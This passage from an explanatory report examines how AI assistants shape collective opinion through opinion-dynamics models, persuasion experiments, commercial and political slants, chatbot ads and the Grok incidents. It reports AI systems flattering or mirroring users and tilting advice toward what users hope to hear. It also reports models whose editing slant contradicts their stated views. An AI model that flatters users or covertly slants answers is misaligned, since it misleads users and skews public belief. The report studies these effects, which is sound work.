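In the DeGroot model, a common source narrows the gap because people far from its position move further than people near it. With β = 0.1, someone 50 points from the assistant's answer moves 5 points toward it, while someone 10 points away moves 1. If real people respond differently, hearing the same answer might leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

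For example, suppose one community thinks 50 percent of the local wells are contaminated and the other thinks 10 percent. Both ask the assistant, which answers 60 percent.

| Response | First community | Second community | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Averaging: both move a tenth of the way to the answer | 51 | 15 | 36 |
| Parallel shift: both move up 3 points | 53 | 13 | 40 |
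| Rejection: the first moves up 1 point, the second down 2 | 51 | 8 | 43 |

These differences build up with repeated use. With h = 9, γ = 0.2 and a starting gap of 2, averaging at β = 0.1 leaves a lasting gap of 0.91, compared with 1.11 without an assistant. If the assistant instead shifts both groups equally, the gap settles at 1.18, because the assistant replaces conversations that would have drawn the groups together but does not draw them together itself. An assistant that only agrees with its users produces the same gap. If the assistant is at +0.5 and the second group moves away by as much as it would have moved closer under averaging, the gap reaches 1.72.

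### Ignoring distant opinions

In bounded-confidence models, people compromise only with opinions fairly close to their own. *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence* (Zheng and Porter, 2026) starts from a version in which two random people meet and, if their opinions differ by less than a confidence bound, ε, both move to the midpoint. On a scale from −1 to +1, the opinions of 10,000 simulated people formed one cluster at ε = 0.7, two at 0.4 and at least three at 0.22.

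An earlier model by Pineda and Buendía adds a single media source that people also ignore if it is too far away. In the standard example with no assistant, the groups settle at +0.56 and −0.56. If people ignore an assistant more than 0.6 away from them (ε = 0.6), an assistant at +0.5 influences only the first group, and the lasting gap is 1.12, about the same as with no assistant. An assistant at 0 is close enough to influence both groups. The source's position therefore determines whether the gap narrows at all, whereas it has no effect on the gap under averaging.

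Zheng and Porter's model has two opposed media sources, at +M and −M, and everyone hears both, however far their opinions are from a source's. A tenth of people's encounters are with these sources, and people are more likely to choose the nearer one. Someone at +0.5 chooses the positive source 92 percent of the time. The model therefore concerns people's preference for media they agree with, and does not show what happens when they ignore a distant source.

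In Zheng and Porter's simulations, the population never split into more than two large clusters. When ε was large enough for a single cluster to form, it stayed at the center if M was 0.4 or less and drifted toward one of the sources if M was higher. Near the center, the average message a person hears is about 2.5M times their own opinion. If chance moves the cluster to +0.01, sources at ±0.3 send it an average message of about +0.0075, which pulls it back toward the center. Sources at ±0.65 send it an average message of about +0.016, which pulls it further out until it settles near 0.58.

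Near the center, κ is 2.5 times the amount of mirroring, M, and drift begins when κ exceeds 1. Two equally strong partisan assistants could therefore unite a population on one side of an issue, and which side would be a matter of chance. But anyone in this model can meet anyone else, so it leaves out the segregation that keeps like-minded groups apart.

### When strong media increase diversity

In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's model of cultural spread, people can influence each other only if they already have something in common. Each person has several cultural features, such as language or diet, and each feature can take one of several values. Neighbors interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they match, and one then copies a feature from the other.

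González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci, in *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence*, added a fixed media message that everyone could hear to a model of social influence. In their example, 2,500 people on a grid each had 10 cultural features, with 35 possible values for each feature. Without the message, the population settled on one culture. When the message made up a small share of people's interactions, everyone adopted its culture. But when its share rose above about 5 percent, the population broke into many cultures, and larger shares produced more of them.

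Peres and Fontanari's explanation, in *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained* (2011), is that the message cannot influence people who share no features with it. If each person has F features with q possible values each, these people make up a share (1 − 1/q)ᶠ of the population at the start, or about 75 percent in this example. Their neighbors can bring them closer to the message by passing on some of its features. A strong message interrupts this process because it quickly makes the first people it influences identical to itself, so they have less in common with everyone else.

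Peres and Fontanari ran simulations with five features and five values. The largest cluster always matched the media and was bigger than all the others combined, which averaged about three people each. "More diversity" here means many small groups of holdouts rather than two large groups moving apart.

The result also depends on the media being unable to influence people who share nothing with them. *Effects of Mass Media and Cultural Drift* describes a version in which the media can influence those people, and there the media make the population more uniform. AI assistants probably fit that version better. Hanania expects people to trust assistants with everyday problems, and someone who already does has at least something in common with them.

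### Reading the same evidence differently

People may also listen to a source but accept only the parts that suit them. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, added it to the DeGroot model. Let x be a person's support for a claim, from 0 to 1, and s the support expressed by a fixed source. The person's next opinion is

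x(t+1) = (wx + xᵇs) / (w + xᵇs + (1−x)ᵇ(1−s))

Here w is the weight on the person's current opinion and b is their bias. The source's case for the claim counts in proportion to xᵇ and its case against in proportion to (1−x)ᵇ, so a believer with a high b gives little weight to the case against. With b = 0, this is ordinary averaging. The table shows how two people, at 0.6 and 0.4, respond to a balanced source, with s = 0.5 and w = 1.

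| Bias (b) | First person | Second person | Gap (was 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

If the source leans toward the claim, at 0.6, two people with b = 1 both move up by 0.03, so the gap between them stays the same. This parallel shift is the borderline case between averaging, which narrows the gap, and polarization, which widens it.

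When b is above 1, repeated exposure drives people to one extreme or the other, and the source's position determines the dividing point. At b = 2, everyone who starts above 1 − s ends up fully convinced and everyone who starts below it ends up fully opposed. A balanced source sends the two people in the table to opposite extremes, but a source at 0.8 fully convinces anyone who starts above 0.2. An assistant that took a clear position could therefore unite people this biased, whereas a neutral one would divide them.

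Dandekar and colleagues also proved that averaging cannot increase disagreement between people who are linked, however strong homophily is. Homophily increases disagreement only when people are also biased. For two equal groups that start on opposite sides, with no outside source, they found that the groups reach consensus if the bias b is below 2/(h+1), stay apart if b is between that value and 1, and go to opposite extremes if b is 1 or more. At h = 9, a bias of 0.2 is enough to prevent agreement, compared with 0.5 at h = 3.

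Disagreement can persist even among people who reason without bias. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) considers two people who see the same endless series of signals and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They eventually agree if both are certain how the signals relate to the truth, but they may not if they are even slightly unsure.

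Suppose one resident puts the chance that the water supply is unsafe at 1/3 and another puts it at 2/3. Both will see every laboratory test. The first expects 75 percent of tests on unsafe water to find contamination, the second expects 80 percent, and both allow a tiny chance that the tests are meaningless. In the long run, 80 percent of the tests find contamination. The second resident becomes almost certain that the water is unsafe. The first, who did not expect this figure from a working test, decides that the tests are meaningless and stays at 1/3. The gap between them has doubled to about 2/3. With these starting beliefs, the lasting gap is at least 1/3 whatever the tests find.

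This requires a great deal of evidence and very precise expectations. Acemoglu and colleagues show that people still end up agreeing despite a little uncertainty if they consider large surprises extremely unlikely, as they would under a normal distribution. They also show that the two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time before moving apart.

Still, the basic point holds with finite data, because evidence that goes beyond what people thought possible can make them doubt its source. In one of the paper's examples, finding nuclear residue at three sites suggests a secret weapons program, but finding it everywhere suggests that the detectors are faulty. An assistant that contradicts a group on every question might similarly lose the group's trust.

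People also judge a source by what it tells them. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) describes simulations in which agents who cared only about accuracy still polarized because of a common method of estimating how reliable their sources were. Larger networks made this worse. If someone trusts an assistant more each time it confirms their views, β is no longer fixed and falls as the distance between their views and the assistant's grows.

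### Experiments on averaging

The most direct tests of the DeGroot model concern how people combine what their neighbors tell them. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, placed people in networks of seven and gave each a private clue about which of two possibilities was true. In each round, participants saw their neighbors' latest guesses and guessed again. Some behaved like DeGroot learners, who follow the majority around them, and others like Bayesians, who work out how much independent information each guess reflects.

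Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated, with wide margins of error, that 10 percent of 665 Indian villagers and 50 percent of 350 Mexican university students were Bayesians. The clearest difference appeared in "clans", groups whose members each have more links inside the group than outside it. When a clan agreed on a wrong answer that Bayesians would have corrected, villagers kept that answer 95 percent of the time, while students did so 30 percent of the time.

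This supports the assumption that many people count repeated information twice. But participants exchanged only yes-or-no guesses, which makes a common source weaker than in the averaging model. Someone who weights five friends and an assistant equally gives the assistant a β of 1/6. If they average degrees of belief, their belief eventually converges to the assistant's, but if they follow the majority, they always side with the five friends when those friends agree.

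Those guessing games didn't involve political identity, but *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) used factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. People saw estimates only from members of their own party, yet both parties' estimates became more accurate and moved closer together. If party members had all given one another's estimates equal weight, their party's average would not have changed. The average can move toward the truth if people with better estimates revise them less, because they then have more influence over the rest.

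This may not happen on every question. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence on a crowd's accuracy depends on the interaction between how centralized that influence is and how people's first estimates are distributed. A widely used assistant makes influence much more centralized than in a group of equals.

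### Parallel persuasion and backfire

Experiments on political persuasion usually find something close to the parallel shift. In the randomized trials that *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) draws on, Democrats and Republicans who read information about a political issue changed their views in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue, just talk data* gives Coppock's example of evidence that free school lunches reduce dropout rates. Such evidence would make both supporters and opponents view free lunches more favorably, but they would still disagree.

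However, trials like these can't easily distinguish a parallel shift from averaging. If the parties' mean answers are 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale and a message argues for 100, averaging with β = 0.05 moves them by 3 and 2 points. Detecting that one-point difference reliably would take about 80,000 people, if each person answers once and answers have a standard deviation of 25 points.

Averaging and a parallel shift are easier to tell apart when a source's position lies between those of the groups. Averaging then moves the groups toward each other, while a parallel shift moves both in the same direction. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, which looks like averaging, though few of their tasks were political.

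How people respond may depend on whether the assistant gives an estimate or new evidence. An estimate, such as "about 30 percent of the wells", gives everyone a point to move toward, while new evidence that contamination is worse than expected moves everyone in the same direction. Many answers contain both, so the averaging model probably gives an upper limit on narrowing for political questions.

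The evidence against rejection is stronger. Coppock calls backfire, in which people move away from unwelcome information, "rare to nonexistent". *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* contrasts older studies, in which unwelcome information often failed to persuade or backfired, with newer ones such as Guess and Coppock (2020), in which partisans moved toward it. Its title suggests that they move less in hostile contexts.

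Ordinary people's arguments rarely backfire either, even though face-to-face politics might provoke more resistance than a survey. According to Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025), about 30 percent of attempts to persuade others succeeded. About 11 percent seemed to backfire, a rate indistinguishable from measurement error.

A shared assistant would still narrow the gap if some people occasionally moved away from its view. If the assistant is at +0.5 and 11 percent of the second group move away from it while everyone else averages their view with its view, the lasting gap is about 0.95. About 43 percent would have to move away before the gap was as wide as with no assistant.

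People would probably have to see the assistant as belonging to the other side to reject it on that scale. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* describes a model in which people dislike making the same choices as the opposing party. They can reach consensus if they see a representative sample of everyone's choices, but they can split if they are shown more of the other party's choices.

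### Chatbots that take a side

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of a party label by having 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot spoke as a member of either the participant's party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant's position.

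Participants' own positions hardly changed. A chatbot from the other party that disagreed with them did not make their views detectably more extreme, which is further evidence against rejection. It did not detectably moderate them either, so the experiment gives little support to averaging.

Participants' feelings about the parties did change. The difference in warmth between their own party and the other one shrank by 11 percent when an opposing-party chatbot agreed with them, and by 7 percent when an own-party chatbot disagreed, compared with when an own-party chatbot agreed. People who feel warmer toward the other side might listen to it more, which would narrow the gap in beliefs even if the chatbot itself persuaded no one. However, almost all these effects had disappeared a month later.

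Real assistants don't state a party affiliation, but people may assume one, as they seem to have done with Grok in Renault and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. If one party gives the same assistant more weight than the other does, the result lies somewhere between those of shared and one-sided use.

In longer arguments, the assistant's position may shift more than the person's. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues assigned people a controversial topic and had some of them debate it for at least ten minutes with a chatbot told to take the opposite view. Their opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.75 for people who only read an opposing statement, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. These averages count changes in either direction, so they don't show whether people moved toward the chatbot's view or away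 from it.

The chatbot changed its position by 1.19 points, or about a third of the original distance between it and the participant. When it had personal information about the participant, it moved 1.48 points, or about 42 percent of the distance. If κ equals either of those shares, the lasting gap is about 1.0 at β = 0.1, so the assistant would still narrow the gap slightly. Both shares are well below the 0.6 to 0.9 inferred from Bisbee and colleagues' simulated partisans. But these chatbots were assigned an opposing view at the start, and an ordinary assistant that starts closer to the middle might change position more or less easily.

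## What a slanted or commercially tuned assistant does to collective belief

If people move even a little toward an assistant's answers, the company that controls those answers can move the average opinion of the assistant's users. It might do this deliberately, to sell something or help a political side, or by accident, because of the websites the assistant searches. The slant, b, is the distance between the assistant's position and the position it would have without these influences.

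### How far a slant moves the average

Conversation between two equal groups doesn't change the midpoint between them, because it moves one group up by as much as it moves the other down. With anchoring and a starting midpoint of M₀, the midpoint settles at the value given earlier for a broadcast source:

M = (γM₀ + βs)/(γ + β)

A slant replaces s with s + b, so it moves the midpoint by

βb/(γ + β)

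At γ = 0.2, the midpoint moves by a third of the slant when β = 0.1 and by 60 percent of it when β = 0.3. Without anchoring, it eventually moves by the whole slant, however small β is.

If both groups hear the same slant, it doesn't change the gap between their beliefs. Suppose 30 percent of the local wells are contaminated, and the two groups start with estimates of 50 and 10 percent. The table uses h = 9 and γ = 0.2.

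| Assistant | First community | Second community | Gap | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 18.9 | 22.2 | 0 |
| Accurate, β = 0.1 | 39.1 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 0 |
| 15 points too low, β = 0.1 | 34.1 | 15.9 | 18.2 | 5 |
| 15 points too low, β = 0.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 9 |

The accurate and slanted assistants narrow the gap equally. As reliance on the slanted one rises, the communities agree more but their average estimate becomes less accurate, so falling disagreement doesn't show that people are approaching the truth. The slant brings the first community closer to the right answer because it is in the opposite direction to that community's own error. But a council that used the average estimate to budget for repairs would plan for too few contaminated wells.

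The shift is smaller at the levels of use that surveys find. With an average β of 0.008, based on Pew's figure for election questions, a 15-point slant moves the average belief by about 0.6 points. With the 0.06 estimated for AI summaries in search results, the same slant moves it by about 3.5 points.

### Slants in edited messages

An assistant can also slant a conversation by rewriting the messages people send each other. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered to improve users' posts with AI. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how such a feature affects the opinions in posts in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They asked nine language models to turn people's arguments about 13 contested topics into posts, or to improve posts people had already written about them, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored each text from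 0 (against) to 1 (in favor).

All nine models shifted opinions in a consistent direction on many of the topics, and models from different companies tended to share slants. For example, they made posts more favorable to gun control and less favorable to atheism. Tsirtsis and colleagues counted only edited posts that stayed on the writer's side of the issue, so the shifts are changes in how strongly a post took its side.

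The models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with the slant of their edits. When asked directly about atheism, the models gave positive answers, but they tended to edit posts in the opposite direction. An audit based only on assistants' stated opinions could therefore miss a slant in their editing.

Some of these slants may not be political. In one of the two collections of texts, Google's Gemma 3 made posts on every topic except atheism more favorable, including those on Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A general tendency to write enthusiastically would produce that pattern. Such a tendency would still affect readers but would not consistently help one party.

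The paper then adds the editor to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Let m be the share of a writer's opinion that survives editing and s the position toward which the editor pulls every message. A post that expresses opinion x reaches its readers as

mx + (1−m)s

If everyone uses the editor, opinions change by

x(t+1) = γx(0) + (1−γ)mWx(t) + (1−γ)(1−m)s

This is the same equation as for an assistant that everyone consults, with β = (1−γ)(1−m). At γ = 0.2, an editor that moves each message an eighth of the way toward its own position has the same effect as an assistant with β = 0.1. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the editor to an "invisible neighbor" who never changes their mind. Readers can't choose to rely on it less, because its position reaches them inside their friends' messages.

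Small edits can add up. If everyone is equally anchored and influence is balanced across the network, the final shift in the average opinion is

(1−γ) / (γ + (1−γ)(1−m))

times the shift that one round of editing would make to people's starting opinions. With the values above, that is 2.7 times. The multiple is highest when the editing is very light, approaching 4 at γ = 0.2 and 9 at γ = 0.1. The average never moves beyond s, though, so a large multiple can still mean a small change.

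Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations on a more realistic network of about 80,000 Twitter users and 1.7 million links between them, using the slants they had measured in Gemma 3. When 60 percent of users had their posts edited, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the initial one-off effect. The shift was largest when opinion started out almost evenly divided and the slant favored the smaller side.

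These simulations assigned starting opinions at random, so they contained no like-minded groups and can't show what happens to the gap between such groups. This matters little for the average, because its formula doesn't include homophily when everyone uses the assistant equally. The simulations also assume that readers treat an edited post as the writer's real opinion and that writers accept every edit.

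When Tsirtsis and colleagues instructed the models to adopt an ideological viewpoint, the models' edits moved in the expected direction. The slant in favor of abortion weakened and then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. A company could therefore easily correct an accidental slant, or introduce a new one, by changing the instructions.

### Selling, targeting and holding attention

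A company that makes money from an assistant has three reasons to adjust its answers, and each affects beliefs differently. If a maker of water filters paid for more alarming answers about the wells, everyone would hear the same slant, which would shift the average belief without changing the gap between groups.

Targeting exposes different people to different slants. The filter maker might pay to alarm one community while the water company pays to reassure the other. If the slants are opposite and equally strong, the average belief stays the same but the gap between the communities widens.

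A company that wants to hold people's attention has a reason to increase mirroring (κ), which is the engagement argument that Brady and Finkel make. Mirroring also weakens a slant. The midpoint then settles at

M = (γM₀ + β(1−κ)s) / (γ + β(1−κ))

At κ = 1, the assistant only repeats its users' opinions, so s drops out. A company that wants to steer those opinions has to make the assistant less flattering.

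The table shows these pressures for groups that start at +1 and −1, with h = 9, γ = 0.2 and β = 0.1.

| The assistant's answers | First group | Second group | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral and the same for all | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Common slant of +0.5 | 0.62 | −0.29 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| +0.5 for the first group, −0.5 for the second | 0.57 | −0.57 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Neutral, with κ = 0.5 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 | 1.03 |
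| Common slant of +0.5, with κ = 0.5 | 0.61 | −0.41 | 0.10 | 1.03 |

Of these, only the opposite slants leave the groups further apart than the 1.11 they would reach without an assistant.

Political competition might encourage targeted advertising. *AI and Social Media* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2025) models an online platform that can charge subscriptions or sell targeted ads. When two parties compete, the platform may rely more on targeted ads, which polarize voters, and the parties then move further apart. If one party dominates, subscriptions are more profitable and this polarization does not occur. The model concerns social media, but a company that runs an assistant has the same choice between subscriptions and ads.

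### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT then had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, though only those on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan may see ads.

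The rules in OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* would prevent the most direct kind of slant. Ads appear below an answer with a label, a separate system selects them, and advertisers cannot change what ChatGPT answers. OpenAI doesn't accept political advertising or place ads near conversations about politics or personal health. A question about whether tap water is safe might count as health and so carry no ads.

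OpenAI already targets the ads in ChatGPT, but not the answers. It selects an ad using the current conversation and, if the user has personalization on, past chats and ChatGPT's memory. Advertisers can also describe the kinds of conversation in which they want their ads to appear.

OpenAI states, "We don't optimize for time spent," and the way advertisers pay gives this some support. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that in most campaigns, advertisers now either pay by the click or aim for results such as purchases. This rewards conversations that lead to a sale more than long ones, although every extra conversation is another chance to show an ad. ChatGPT may therefore face more commercial pressure toward selling than Brady and Finkel's comparison with social media suggests.

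The boundary between answers and advertising could also become less clear. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which people who click on an ad can chat with an assistant sponsored by the advertiser. The advertiser has an obvious reason to slant the assistant's answers, but at least the user has chosen to talk to a seller.

Microsoft's Copilot carried ads before ChatGPT did, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, reports that a Google DeepMind job listing shows plans for Gemini app ads based on users' conversations.

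Anthropic has kept ads out of Claude. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that when an ad influences an assistant's answer, users may not be able to tell whether a recommendation has a commercial motive. It adds that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to encourage more use. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has promoted Claude's lack of ads in its advertising, but the argument about hidden motives has some experimental support.

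In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot with no ads, with labeled ads or with unlabeled ads written into its answers. People struggled to notice the ads and rated answers with unlabeled ads more highly. When they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. The experiment measured what people thought of the chatbot, so we can't infer from it how far sponsored answers change beliefs about a product.

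In experiments, politically slanted chatbots have changed people's opinions. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025), about 300 Democrats and Republicans discussed unfamiliar political topics and divided a city budget with a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral. Those given a slanted chatbot moved toward its side, even when it opposed their own. People who knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

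AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reviews studies in which chatbots were most persuasive when they stayed calm, offered evidence and acknowledged people's concerns. Storytelling, testimonials and attempts to provoke anger worked less well. Slanted answers that persuade people could therefore look much like ordinary helpful advice.

### Advice that people would like to believe

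An assistant might slant its answers to please the person asking. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI adviser that knows more than the user about a fact that affects the user's interests. The adviser's goal combines accuracy with how well off the user feels, so it has a reason to tilt its advice toward what the user would like to believe.

Suppose, to simplify, that the true share of contaminated wells is either 20 or 40 percent, and that the assistant always gives a figure halfway between the truth and what the user hopes to hear. A homeowner who hopes for 0 percent hears 10 or 20 percent, while a resident who is suing the water company and hopes for 60 percent hears 40 or 50 percent. If both take the answers literally, they end up 30 percentage points apart whichever share is true.

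A homeowner who understands the tilt can correct for it by doubling the answer. But the two possible answers are now only 10 points apart instead of 20, and chatbots' answers also vary by chance, so the homeowner is less sure which figure is right. In Egorov and Sonin's model, too, users who understand the tilt remove the predictable part of it but still learn less, because the advice responds less to the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, and their beliefs become more polarized and more extreme.

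They also find that people who already know more receive more informative and less tilted advice, so the assistant is least helpful to those who need it most. Advice can also get worse when users are better at interpreting it. For instance, an adviser that expects users to discount its reassurance may exaggerate more.

The tilt also does the most damage when people's hopes and beliefs differ. The paper's summary, reproduced by the Living Library, calls this "contrary to the familiar echo-chamber intuition". A homeowner who hopes the water is safe but suspects it isn't has more to lose from false comfort than one who hopes it is safe and already believes it. The measure κ can't capture this difference, because it compares an assistant's answers with what people believe, not with what they want to be true.

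How far this applies to real users depends on how many recognize the slant and adjust for it. The ordinary chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested was sycophantic, yet it made people's decisions more accurate on tasks with an objectively right answer. One explanation they consider is that people adjusted for the flattery, as Egorov and Sonin's sophisticated users do. About a tenth of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that a more sycophantic chatbot would bring people's choices closer together. But people may be less willing to discount an answer that favors their own party.

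### Political tuning and Grok

Grok is the clearest example of a company changing an assistant's politics. In May 2025, it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to the instructions Grok receives before every conversation, and started publishing those instructions. In July, xAI added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler in its posts, and xAI removed the instruction.

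*The New York Times* (2025), in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By July 11, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. xAI could change Grok's political positions, but it could not control the result precisely.

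Later tests, including Burn-Murdoch's and the forced choice between candidates, also found a lean to the right, though its size depended on the task. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses Grok to add background to other people's posts. They recreated it with X's published instructions and collected 1,170 statements about 78 posts on abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life.

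Grok supported the post's view in 35 percent of its statements about pro-choice posts and opposed it in 10 percent. For pro-life posts, it supported the view in more than half of its statements and opposed it in 4 percent. After allowing for repeated statements about the same posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 38 points.

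These figures show mirroring as well as a slant. If each pro-life statement scores +1, each pro-choice statement −1 and each neutral one 0, the average is −0.25 for pro-choice posts and roughly +0.55 for pro-life posts. If the pro-choice posts are at −1 and the pro-life posts at +1, κ is about 0.4 and the common position, s, is about +0.25.

Here Grok adapted to the post, not to its reader. Someone who mostly reads posts from their own side would therefore see mostly supportive explanations.

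Most of the slant came from a one-sentence guideline in the instructions that called for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is online slang for bold and unconcerned with others' approval.) Adding this guideline to the other three increased the difference in support by 20 points. Without it, neither that difference nor the smaller difference in opposition was statistically significant. The posts were from 2016 and covered only one subject, so the guideline might have a different effect on other topics.

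### Slants that nobody chose

An assistant can also pick up a slant from its sources. Miyazaki and Hall asked five AI models which party a voter should support in Japan's general election of February 8, 2026. For a voter with left-leaning policy views, the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, according to Stanford FSI, an international studies institute. But when the models had no information about the voter's views, three of the five usually recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party, so the models had no general bias toward the left.

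Miyazaki and Hall attribute the result at least partly to what the models could find online. Many news organizations block AI companies' web crawlers, while some campaign websites are fully open. In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall adds that models trained to avoid accusations of bias often repeat political claims instead of evaluating them. A party that publishes openly could therefore influence an assistant's answers without paying anyone.

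This slant affected people differently depending on their views, so it resembles targeting more than a slant shared by all users. A left-leaning voter received advice from further to the left, while a voter who revealed nothing usually did not. The slant came from uneven access, which a company would have to fix separately from the skewed training data in Acemoglu and colleagues' aggregator model, for example by paying news organizations for their articles.

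### What slanted television did to votes

No experiment has yet measured how a slanted assistant affects a whole population over several years. The best comparison comes from cable television. The conservative channel Fox News launched in October 1996 and reached some American towns before others. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) studied 9,256 towns and compared how the vote changed between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections in those that had the channel by 2000 and those that did not.

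Republicans gained an extra 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had Fox News. Only some residents watched it, so the effect on viewers was larger. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the channel convinced between 3 and 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience.

To convert these figures roughly into values of β, let 0 stand for not voting Republican and 1 for voting Republican, and suppose Fox News was at 1. In the long run, a viewer who starts at 0 then shifts by β/(γ + β). With γ = 0.2, a 3 percent shift corresponds to a β of about 0.006, and a 28 percent shift to about 0.08. The higher β is close to the reliance on chatbots estimated from Luettgau and colleagues' trials. The lower one is similar to the average β if only 8 percent of people consult an assistant.

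The comparison is limited because Fox News viewers watched for hours and knew roughly what kind of channel they had chosen, while a chatbot answers a particular question and may seem neutral. Still, the result shows that a slanted source can move a population's average even when people have many other sources, as the formula predicts. The overall shift was small, but a small shift can matter in a close election like the presidential election of 2000, which was decided by 537 votes in Florida.

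### What could limit a slant

Competition between assistants helps if people can use one without the slant. Suppose half the people in each group use an assistant with a slant of +0.5 and half use a neutral one. At β = 0.1, the average moves by 0.08 instead of 0.17, and the gap stays at 0.91. If the whole first group uses the slanted assistant and the whole second group uses the neutral one, the average still moves by 0.08, but the gap settles at 1.02. Competition can therefore turn a shared error into a disagreement if people choose assistants that suit their politics. It also does little about slants that rival models share, and many models shared slants in Tsirtsis and colleagues' editing tests.

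Audits detect some slants better than others. The Princeton study of ChatGPT compared the answers each user got with and without memory, which isolates personalization but cancels out any slant that all users get. To find a common slant, auditors need to compare the assistant's answers with an outside source, such as a laboratory result. Egorov and Sonin propose a way to test for tilted advice when the facts can't be varied. Auditors would change a simulated user's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently, then use the differences between the answers to work out how strongly the assistant responds to the facts.

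The Grok audit succeeded because X had published Grok's instructions, which let researchers remove one sentence at a time. A slant that a company introduces during training would be harder to trace. Publishing instructions is also largely voluntary. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European law probably permits the slants they found. The EU AI Act's strict rules for election systems apply only to AI whose makers intend it to influence voting, and a tool for improving posts has another purpose. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to address risks to public debate, but it's unclear whether a court would count slanted editing as such a risk.

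The US Federal Trade Commission has proposed treating hidden steering of AI assistants' answers as deception. According to The New Republic, the agency reasons that companies market their assistants as accurate, so changing the answers in ways users wouldn't expect could mislead customers. Some lawyers doubt that the proposal would survive in court. It also creates a risk that officials, in deciding which slants are deceptive, could pressure companies to adopt the government's preferred position.

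Disclosure lets people discount what they read, but labels can become less noticeable. According to Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, Google once gave its search ads a colored background, which faded to white over the years. A label on an ad also doesn't show whether the answer above it is slanted. In Egorov and Sonin's model, users learn less from slanted advice than from honest advice even when they know about the slant.

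Users may notice a slant if it's crude or if the assistant has a partisan reputation, as Grok seems to have. Milder slants are harder to detect. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier highlights a finding that people thought flattering and balanced answers were equally neutral. People often check a doubtful claim by asking someone they know, but this works poorly when everyone is exposed to the same slant. If the neighbors use the same assistant, their estimates of how many wells are contaminated will have shifted in the same direction.
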